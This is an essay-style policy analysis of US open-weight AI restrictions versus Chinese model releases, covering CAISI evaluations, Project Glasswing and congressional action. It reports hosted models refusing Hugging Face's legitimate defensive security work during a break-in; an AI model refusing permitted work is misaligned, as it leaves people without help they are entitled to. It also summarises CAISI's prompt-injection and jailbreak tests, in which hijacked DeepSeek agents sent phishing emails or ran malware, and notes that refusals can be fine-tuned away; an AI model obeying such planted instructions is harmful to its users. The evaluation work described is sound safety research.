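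Before publishing, OpenAI tested what a malicious user could do with the larger model. It fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then compared it with existing open-weight models, including Chinese ones. OpenAI found that its model might add slightly to what the others could do in biology but would not substantially advance what open weights made possible, and it gave this as one of its reasons for publishing. This is the test of marginal risk that NTIA had recommended a year earlier, with Chinese releases as part of the baseline. OpenAI's reasoning was therefore much the same as the holdout argument.

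The year 2025 began with alarm about Chinese open-weight models, but it also included a very popular American release, gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* compared downloads from Hugging Face in the first month after each model's release. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out in November 2025, had 10% as many as R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had more than twice as many as R1. Download counts are a rough guide to how much a model is used, partly because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, and one of the gpt-oss models is small enough to run on a home computer.

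### The government tests DeepSeek

The evaluation of Kimi came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had published its first major study of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a May update of R1, and the newer V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. The results therefore apply to the models that anyone can download.

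The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test. The table gives some of the scores as percentages. CAISI republished these scores in its report on Kimi.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking-competition problems | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
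| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the study showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That fairly describes the hacking results, but V3.1 and GPT-5 were less than one percentage point apart on MMLU-Pro. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the government's phrase "adversary AI", which gives an idea of how the government presented the findings.

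The scores for gpt-oss are especially relevant to the holdout argument. OpenAI's open-weight model did better than V3.1 on both hacking tests and worse on the other four in the table. If an American rule had stopped OpenAI from publishing it in August 2025, a hacker who turned to DeepSeek would have had a somewhat weaker tool, while a programmer or a scientist might have had a better one. Three months later, Kimi K2 Thinking passed gpt-oss on CVE-Bench with 50.5%, but it scored only 40.0% on Cybench. The rule might therefore have delayed some hacking ability by a few months. This is a rough estimate, since the differences are modest and CAISI's September study did not include other Chinese developers' models, which could have been closer substitutes.

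CAISI also tested security by hiding malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read during a task. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running leading American models. In simulations, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. When CAISI instead applied a common jailbreak to plainly malicious requests, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

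These are good reasons for a business to be careful with DeepSeek's models. The jailbreak result is weaker evidence of the danger of open weights in general, because anyone who has the weights of a better-protected model can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it. DeepSeek acknowledged this weakness in its paper on R1.

### Which claims held up

Later evidence supports the claim that China could keep producing strong models under chip controls. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the American frontier when CAISI tested it in April 2026. That result also supports Amodei's assessment from January 2025, when he described V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. The two sides had presented these as competing views of DeepSeek, but they are compatible, because China could produce strong models despite the controls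 and still trail the American frontier.

DeepSeek's claim to have matched o1 was fair for a limited set of tasks. Even Amodei thought R1 had essentially reproduced o1, with similar results. But o1 was strongest at problems with checkable answers, and in September R1 solved only a quarter of the tasks in CAISI's software engineering test. Some readers wrongly took the launch as a sign that China had drawn level in AI as a whole.

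So far, Amodei has been wrong about how long other companies could keep up. He described early 2025 as a "crossover point" at which several companies could build good reasoning models because the method was new and still cheap. He expected this to end rapidly as spending rose. Instead, CAISI reported at the end of 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the frontier of open-weight models. In July 2026, NIST published CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

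The government's claims about cost did not last either. In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. When CAISI repeated the comparison with V4 Pro, DeepSeek's model was cheaper than the most competitive American one on five of seven benchmarks. The claims about security may be weakening too, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

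Amodei's largest prediction, that AI will probably surpass almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, is still unresolved. His argument for chip controls depends on whether China can get millions of chips by then.

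## The case that US restrictions achieve little

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and officials in Washington began to discuss restricting Chinese models. Much of the American technology industry objected. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that more than 200 start-ups wrote to the government on 22 July to oppose a ban. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft and others published a letter against "premature restrictions". Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes the text and reports more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Meta and Hugging Face were among them, as were Google and OpenAI after some delay, but Anthropic did not sign.

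Most of these companies objected to a ban on Americans using Chinese weights, which is different from a ban on Americans publishing their own. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was worried about both. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model well above the level of GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2.

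Opponents of restrictions often combine claims about safety with claims about competition, though the claims are easier to judge one at a time. Many of these opponents also have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies run their own models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), the computer scientist Yoav Artzi complained that the whole debate was opportunistic and that everyone involved seemed at times to keep it shallow on purpose.

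### Attackers will use Chinese weights

Lambert argues that if the United States bans a model and China does not, a criminal can still easily use it. He thinks only a global agreement could limit what open models can do, and that the world is not close to one. He also doubts that keeping a model on a company's servers protects it very well, since outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos while it was still in a private test. But a company can cut off an intruder's access to a hosted model, which it can't do once someone has downloaded the weights.

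Dario Amodei, who declined to sign the letter, accepts part of this. In a reply on Anthropic's website, he wrote that stopping American businesses from using open weights would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He says these would also have to be global to be effective, and the Chinese government would have to agree to them.

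A US restriction would stop only the American weights that companies would otherwise have published, so how much it would keep from attackers depends partly on how those models compare with Chinese open ones. A press report quoted by Lambert said that Chinese open models had a substantial lead over the others available in mid-2026. If that is also true of hacking and biology, a ban on American releases would have denied attackers almost nothing. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a UK AISI estimate that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, but a restriction on publishing weights would not affect those closed models.

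This argument is strong, but the people who make it want American open models to catch up, which would weaken it. Lambert hopes an American company will soon publish a model as capable as the coming Chinese ones. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, says he wants American open models to be the best in the world. The better American open models become, the longer a restriction could delay attackers.

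The value of such a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Zuckerberg thinks early access is useful to them, and proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He intends this to avoid delaying releases, but if the repairs take longer than the rest of the training, extra months before publication would help too.

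The companies behind the July letter reply that restrictions hurt defenders, who need models as capable as the attackers'. Their best example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 during the July break-in after hosted models refused to help. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that it tried Anthropic's Fable 5 first, then contained the attack "very quickly" with the Chinese model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

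The case shows that open weights can be valuable in an emergency, but it is poor evidence against a US restriction on publishing weights, because GLM-5.2 would still have been available. If Chinese weights are a good enough substitute for attackers, they should usually be good enough for defenders too.

Some defenders, however, can't use Chinese models. Lambert wrote in 2025 that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models come from China (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some of these companies can't use them even though they know that weights on their own servers send nothing back to the developer. Criminals don't have to follow such rules. A US restriction on publishing weights could therefore leave attackers about as well equipped as before and some hospitals or banks worse equipped. How much worse would depend on whether they could get a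 hosted American model that would help with security work.

Amodei also disputes the assumption that wide access favours defenders. He worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Zuckerberg thinks there are too few precedents to say how likely this is. He would concentrate on controlling dangerous materials, and adjust if harmful examples appear. That may be too late for open weights, because a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, as the companies concede in their letter.

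### Developers will build on Chinese models and Chinese norms

Zuckerberg wants the leading AI systems to "encode our values" and thinks the best way to do this is to distribute American systems widely. If Americans publish less, developers elsewhere will build on Chinese models, whose makers must follow Beijing's content rules. China may also gain diplomatically. Fortune (2026) observed that President Xi Jinping was using much the same language about openness as the American companies in their letter.

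American companies are already building on Chinese weights. According to Kitson, Coinbase and Shopify have used Qwen, Kimi and GLM models to cut costs. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, said on the All-In Podcast in July 2026 that the coding company Cursor and the start-up Thinking Machines had both further trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on their own data. In his view, a model altered in this way is "not a Chinese model anymore" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026).

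Sacks was defending the freedom to use Chinese weights, but if he is right, there is less reason to fear Chinese norms. Where the data goes depends on who runs the server, as the China specialist Samm Sacks argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, but it is harder to be sure how a model will behave. Lambert pointed out that without the training data, nobody can rule out that a model puts hidden weaknesses into the code it writes or carries some Chinese political influence into Western businesses. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which the security of the code several Chinese models wrote varied with who the user was. Further training may not remove a fault that the company doing it has not noticed.

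The main difficulty with this argument is that Chinese models became popular while American companies were free to publish. The Manhattan Institute blames the companies, whose releases are voluntary and irregular, so developers can't plan around them. It proposes protecting the leading American companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, in exchange for publishing capable models on a regular schedule. Zuckerberg puts more of the blame on government, because American developers face extra restrictions on their training data. Neither explanation involves a ban on publishing weights. Leaving publication legal is not enough to solve the problem, though a ban would presumably make it worse by ending American releases.

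A restriction can also reduce US influence and still work. A government might decide that keeping a model for designing pathogens out of public hands was worth losing some users to Alibaba, but it would need to know how much influence it would lose.

### American research will lose its open base

Lambert began the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025 to get the United States to train more open models. His manifesto, Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, says that modern AI research depends on open weights. Academics need them because they have to test new training methods on a model, and companies that sell access to hosted models rarely let outsiders change those models freely. Lambert argues that the closed companies spend most of their effort on their next model, while outside researchers work on ideas that may become useful in two, five or ten years.

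Lambert's best example is reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the method behind R1. It was the most exciting research area at the time, and most of the work on it used Alibaba's Qwen models, which were good at mathematics and programming. Lambert counted at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one. He recommended that the United States maintain at least one laboratory with 10,000 or more leading chips to train open models.

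The Qwen example can also support the opposite conclusion. Researchers could do this work without a leading American open model because Chinese weights were free. But they did not fully know how Alibaba had trained the model, since the company, like most developers, does not publish its training data. That can matter a great deal when a researcher is trying to tell whether a new method taught the model something or only brought out what it had already learned. Relying on Chinese weights is also risky if China might stop publishing them. An ordinary American open-weight release would remove that risk but would not reveal the training data, which is why Lambert wants developers to publish their data and training code as well.

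The harm to research would depend on how the government wrote the rule. Meta's original LLaMA models became standard in laboratories partly because they fit on common chips. A restriction on only the most capable models would still allow the release of small ones like these, and Amodei says he supports exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Researchers could also still publish papers, which is how Google shared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

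Lambert answers that researchers need the strongest models too, and that a threshold that looks high today will soon cover ordinary models. He expects officials to raise it much more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because the closed companies have better lobbyists. His worry is reasonable if the threshold is fixed, but weaker if officials update it regularly.

### Only law-abiding companies will obey

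The final claim is that a restriction moves business from people who follow it to people who don't, without reducing the danger. In Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026), one founder predicts that hundreds of American companies would "instantly die" if they lost access to Chinese models. Lambert thinks a ban would handicap well-meaning users while "all the bad actors" kept access.

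This is largely true of a ban on using Chinese weights, and Amodei agrees that such a ban would not stop attackers. But a ban on publishing restrains the supplier, so it can affect even criminals who would never obey it. If OpenAI doesn't publish a model, a hacker cannot download it and has to look for a substitute. The ban's effect therefore depends on how good the Chinese weights are.

Business could still move abroad. Zuckerberg warns that any policy that slows American releases, "even by a month", could put American leadership at risk. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen remarked that the June 2026 order to Anthropic came at an unfortunate time, just as GLM-5.2 was attracting attention, though that order concerned hosted models. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, replying in *An open letter to David Sacks*, accepted that China was closing the gap but denied that too much regulation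 was the reason.

The US government has so far been more lenient with open weights than with hosted models. In August 2026 the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. Nobody has therefore observed what happens to the market when US law stops an open release, so the loss of customers remains a plausible prediction.

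US restrictions could even increase some risks if they led users to switch to Chinese models. CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than American ones, so a company that switched to one might become easier to attack. Hedlin similarly argues that the United States will cede the field to China unless it makes safer open-weight models a national priority.

Lambert and Sacks also accuse Anthropic of using safety to protect itself from competition. Amodei replies that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. These motives are a good reason to check each side's claims, but a self-interested company can still be right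 about whether a rule would work.

### What would have to be true

A weight restriction is futile as a safety measure only if Chinese developers already publish models at least as good as the American ones it would stop, or will do so before defenders can make much use of the delay. The Chinese models must be as good at the dangerous task itself, and attackers must be able to run them. Chinese developers must also be able to keep up without American weights to learn from.

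The case also depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish weights and on Beijing letting them. Lambert describes China as "very risk-sensitive" and says that Chinese developers, too, assess the dangers of their models. He means this as reassurance, but it is also a reason to doubt that they will keep publishing. If Z.ai decided not to publish a model because it was too good at hacking, an American rule against publishing an equally capable model would no longer be pointless.

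The claims about competition hold only if American companies are willing to publish models good enough to win back developers and researchers, and the law is what is stopping them. The claim that a restriction disarms defenders holds only if many organisations can use American open weights, cannot use Chinese ones, and have no suitable hosted model.

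## The case that US restrictions still matter

The holdout argument's conclusion that a restriction leaves access unchanged is true only once Chinese developers have caught up. People who defend withholding powerful models care mostly about the months before that. Anthropic has used such a period to help defenders fix software, although it says it has never advocated a ban on open weights.

### What a restriction removes

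Suppose a US restriction stops an American company from publishing a model's weights, and L months later a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The restriction has then delayed public access to that capability by L months, and keeping it in force longer doesn't add to the delay.

L ends when an equally capable open model appears anywhere outside American jurisdiction, not only in China. If U is the capability of the best American open model and F that of the best foreign one, the public has access to max(U, F) without a restriction and F with one. A restriction therefore reduces the capability available to the public only when the United States leads in open models.

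Chinese open models were generally ahead in mid-2026, so restricting American ones might have made little difference then. But OpenAI's gpt-oss had beaten DeepSeek's V3.1 at hacking the year before, and Meta wants its open models to be the best in the world. A defender of restrictions can treat them as a precaution for when an American company is about to release an open model stronger than any already available. The rule could exempt American models no stronger than the best foreign open model, much as BIS exempted closed models weaker than the best open one.

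The effect also recurs with each generation of models. If American companies published a stronger model every six months and Chinese developers matched each one four months later, a restriction would leave the public with a weaker best open-weight model for four months in every six, although each capability would arrive only four months late.

After month L the rule prevents nothing, and keeping it in force would only deny the American model to people who have some reason to prefer it, which suggests making the restriction temporary. Commey compares four policies, including a "defender-first window", in which selected defenders get the model early and everyone else gets it later. With Commey's illustrative starting values, the window does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards and clearly better than permanent control. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13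 inputs, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the window in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities and depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, but the results suggest that a temporary restriction can be reasonable where a permanent one is not.

Waiting also keeps a choice open, because a company can publish a withheld model later but cannot recall one it has published.

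### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives some idea of what defenders can do with the interval. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, dates its launch to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from commercial release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that uses software flaws to break into systems) from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to acquire this ability and wanted defenders to have a head start.

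About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software began searching their own code with the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May these organisations and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. In June, Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that Anthropic was expanding the programme.

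CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives a later count, from October. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 had so far been rated high or critical. The count relies on a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

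The interval ended when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. If the two models are equally good at building exploits, L was a little under five months, and Glasswing's partners found all 129,000 flaws in that time. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers could have started searching Firefox for flaws on the same day as Mozilla.

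Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model. The company also withheld the weights voluntarily, so Glasswing shows how defenders can use an interval but is not evidence that they need a law to get one. A law would matter if a company intended to publish a similar model.

*Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, disputes that there was much of an interval. Within weeks of the launch, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same code by combining older open-weight models. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If they are right, L was close to zero for finding flaws. But attackers also need to turn flaws into working exploits, which is the ability Fasano and colleagues say was new, and for that L could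 still have been almost five months.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 is weak evidence about what would have happened if anyone could download a model with similar hacking abilities. Epoch AI mentions the launch as another reason for doubt, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and no catastrophe followed. But OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on its own servers, where the company could refuse requests and close accounts.

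### Whether defenders can finish in time

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic said so few had been patched partly because it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public.

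By November, that explanation no longer accounted for the flaws found in spring. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic, of which 217 (about 0.6%) were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Some findings did not need fixing. Anthropic had marked about 1,654 as duplicates, and the curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

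*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the 217 as the result of the whole project. That must be too low, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. VulnCheck's count evidently misses many of the repairs partners made to their own products. Companies can also work much faster than volunteers. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in code they controlled. Still, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had found were probably unpatched when GLM-5.3's weights appeared.

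Commey's model helps show how much this matters. In it, defenders finish deploying protection at a yearly rate μ, so they take 1/μ years on average. If an equally capable AI model arrives at a known date, L years after the defenders start, each defender's chance of having finished by then is 1 − e^(−μL). Commey's illustrative value for μ is 2.5, which means an average of just under five months. At that rate, about 65% of defenders would finish within a five-month interval, compared with only about 19% if the average defender needed two years.

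A longer restriction doesn't help defenders who are that slow, because it cannot delay the foreign model. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need an average of two years, while attackers get a substitute in an average of three months. A defender then has about an 11% chance of finishing first, whether the restriction lasts one year or indefinitely.

Even 65% may overstate the protection, since an attacker needs only one missed flaw to get into a company. Anthropic therefore also recommends measures that do not depend on patching every flaw in time, such as safer default settings, better logs and two-factor authentication. Organisations can start on these during the interval without knowing which flaws a future model will find.

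A delay helps even if defenders do nothing with it, because it spares the public attacks with that model during that time. This matters most for capabilities that could cause enormous harm, such as designing a pathogen, because even one month of exposure is dangerous. The argument is weaker for ordinary cybercrime, which would still happen, only later.

Another objection is that the lag, L, is shrinking. According to Commey, UK AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. If L fell from five months to two and a half and defenders worked at the same speed, the share who finish in time would fall from 65% to about 41%. If they also worked twice as fast, the share would stay at 65%, because it depends only on their speed, μ, multiplied by L. Some companies seem to be speeding up. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the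 usual number of patches, but the open-source figures are much less encouraging.

Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. A supporter of restrictions can accept that forecast and still argue that delay would give governments more time to prepare. The disagreement is then over whether officials would use the extra months to secure hospitals and power grids or to enforce the restriction.

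### Defenders who lose access

Withholding weights can also hurt the people it is supposed to help, as Hugging Face found in July when hosted models refused to help with its work. Commey shows that a restriction gives sophisticated attackers better access than defenders if the attackers find substitutes faster.

Defenders of withholding reply that a company can keep its weights private and still give security workers a model that refuses less. In October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme for vetted security teams. Open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure can apply for the merged programme's basic tier, which covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. The least restricted tier is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government vet these organisations together.

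That helps organisations that Anthropic accepts and that are willing to send it their data. For others, Commey suggests placing a vetted model on the defender's own servers without publishing it. This would have met Hugging Face's need for privacy. But someone would have to choose the recipients before an emergency, and a thief would have more places to steal the weights from.

### American weights and Chinese progress

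So far L has been treated as independent of what American companies do. But if Chinese developers build on American weights, publishing those weights makes the equivalent Chinese model appear sooner. If that model would appear in month L with the American weights available and in month L + d without them, the restriction removes L + d months of open access. Commey makes the same point about US support for open models, which may strengthen defenders at home while "hastening substitution abroad".

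Developers who download a model's weights can examine its design and train it further without needing an account that the provider could close. Chinese developers can also distil hosted models, so restricting weights would block only one way of learning from American models. The value of d is probably small while the best open models are Chinese, because Z.ai can learn more from Moonshot's weights than from a weaker American model. It could become much larger if Meta published a model well ahead of theirs. It could also be negative if a restriction drove enough users and talent to Chinese companies to speed up their progress.

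Anthropic prefers to lengthen the Chinese lag directly, by limiting China's access to chips and stopping large-scale distillation. These policies would work without a weight restriction, but if they succeeded, the longer lag would make such a restriction more valuable.

### Asking China to stop

An agreement with China could delay open access beyond month L by preventing the Chinese release. Supporters of restrictions argue that the United States cannot credibly ask for such an agreement while its own companies publish weights freely. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why Z.ai should withhold a model that an American company would be allowed to release.

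Anthropic thinks limited cooperation with China may be possible, particularly against biological weapons, because preventing an attack is in China's interest too. The company proposes mandatory safety tests, and an essay in Tech Policy Press argues that such tests also need a ban on dangerous models that fail them, including open-weight ones. The US government would have trouble proposing such a system after exempting open-weight models from its own voluntary tests.

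However, the United States could offer to restrict its companies in return for a Chinese commitment, and might get more that way than by restricting them first on its own. It would need the legal power to keep its side of the bargain, and it may not have that power while export law exempts published technology and the courts have not decided whether weights are speech. The argument from credibility is therefore a clearer case for creating that power than for using it immediately.

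There is also little evidence that American restraint influences Chinese developers. Z.ai did give selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. This resembles Glasswing on a much smaller scale, but Z.ai may have had its own reasons for doing it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the model under the MIT licence after two weeks of tests.

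## The case for acting on Chinese releases instead

The holdout argument is based on the premise that American policy can't change Chinese releases. But some officials and analysts in Washington think that if Chinese weights would undermine an American restriction, the government should act on those weights too. They have proposed limiting the use of Chinese models in the United States, helping American developers replace them, and negotiating with Beijing.

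An agreement with Beijing could reduce what attackers can download. Limiting the use of Chinese models and offering American alternatives would not do that directly. Those measures are mainly meant to keep American companies and agencies from depending on models they can't fully trust.

### Bans on government use

By December 2026 the United States had barred DeepSeek from federal agencies, but private companies could still use Chinese models in their own business. The restrictions began with DeepSeek's app. According to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*, a Pentagon technology agency started blocking it on 28 January 2025, eight days after the release of R1. The Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states also barred DeepSeek from government devices. In June 2025 members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial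 AI Act, which, according to The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025), would ban Chinese AI from the federal government.

In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they had. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) dates the order to 24 July, though the government did not make it public until 19 October. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days from the date of the order to request exceptions, so the deadline passed before the order became public.

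The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued similar orders. The civilian order is broader because it also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models, according to a law firm's note, Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Contractors must check what they and their subcontractors use on government work. They have three business days to report any DeepSeek product they find, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the civilian order is not a general ban on use by private businesses or individuals.

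Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own online service, which keeps data on servers in China and collects personal information when people open accounts. Those reasons do not apply to weights that an agency runs itself. DHS also said the models themselves might contain malware, but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models are easy to hijack would have been a better reason to remove the weights.

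CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that the order names no other Chinese developer. An agency could presumably replace a DeepSeek model with one from Moonshot or Alibaba without violating the order.

### The ban considered after Kimi K3

The administration considered going much further in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff spent weeks debating options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese developers, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them.

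Some of the ideas were a year old. The Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2025 and discussed adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. The White House had also discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal responsibility for any failure. Officials who feared regulation would slow American AI blocked the earlier proposals, according to an Axios report summarised in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*.

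The Hindustan Times article suggests that American companies would probably need a licence to use models from a laboratory on the Entity List. But the list mainly restricts exports to a company, and downloading weights from the company is not an export to it. Z.ai is already on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee noted in a November report, and that did not stop Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 during the July break-in. Treasury sanctions could go further, because they can prohibit most dealings with a company, including payments for a licence or support.

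After the technology industry objected, the administration put these measures aside to concentrate on making American models more competitive, but it kept discouraging the use of Chinese ones. A source close to the government told Axios that the approach was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and consisted of procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* also quotes Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, on how such a policy might work. The government would create enough legal uncertainty to make banks and other regulated companies avoid Chinese models, but would try not to scare the large cloud companies into dropping them, since start-ups would then go to "sketchier providers".

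This kind of pressure may already have affected Cursor, the coding tool whose developer, Anysphere, built its own model from Kimi K2.5. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told Congress it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", though no law required it to. But SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August 2026, develops the Grok models, so it also had a commercial reason to switch.

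### The House inquiry

Cursor made that statement to two House committees, Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which were investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. The investigation began on 29 April 2026 with letters to Cursor's parent, Anysphere, and to Airbnb. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that the committees asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them, and what contact they had with the developers. The committees later questioned DoorDash too. They also wanted to know whether American policy left companies any choice besides expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

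Over seven months the committees reviewed documents and internal evaluations from the three companies. They received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held private meetings with federal agencies and researchers. This gave them good evidence about why particular companies chose Chinese models but weaker evidence about the whole economy, and outsiders can't check the classified part. The leading American developers the committees consulted compete with the Chinese ones, so they may have had an interest in the outcome.

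The committees' joint report, published on 20 November, made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describe the main ones:

- ban all Chinese-developed models, not only DeepSeek's, from federal systems and federal contract work;
- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them;
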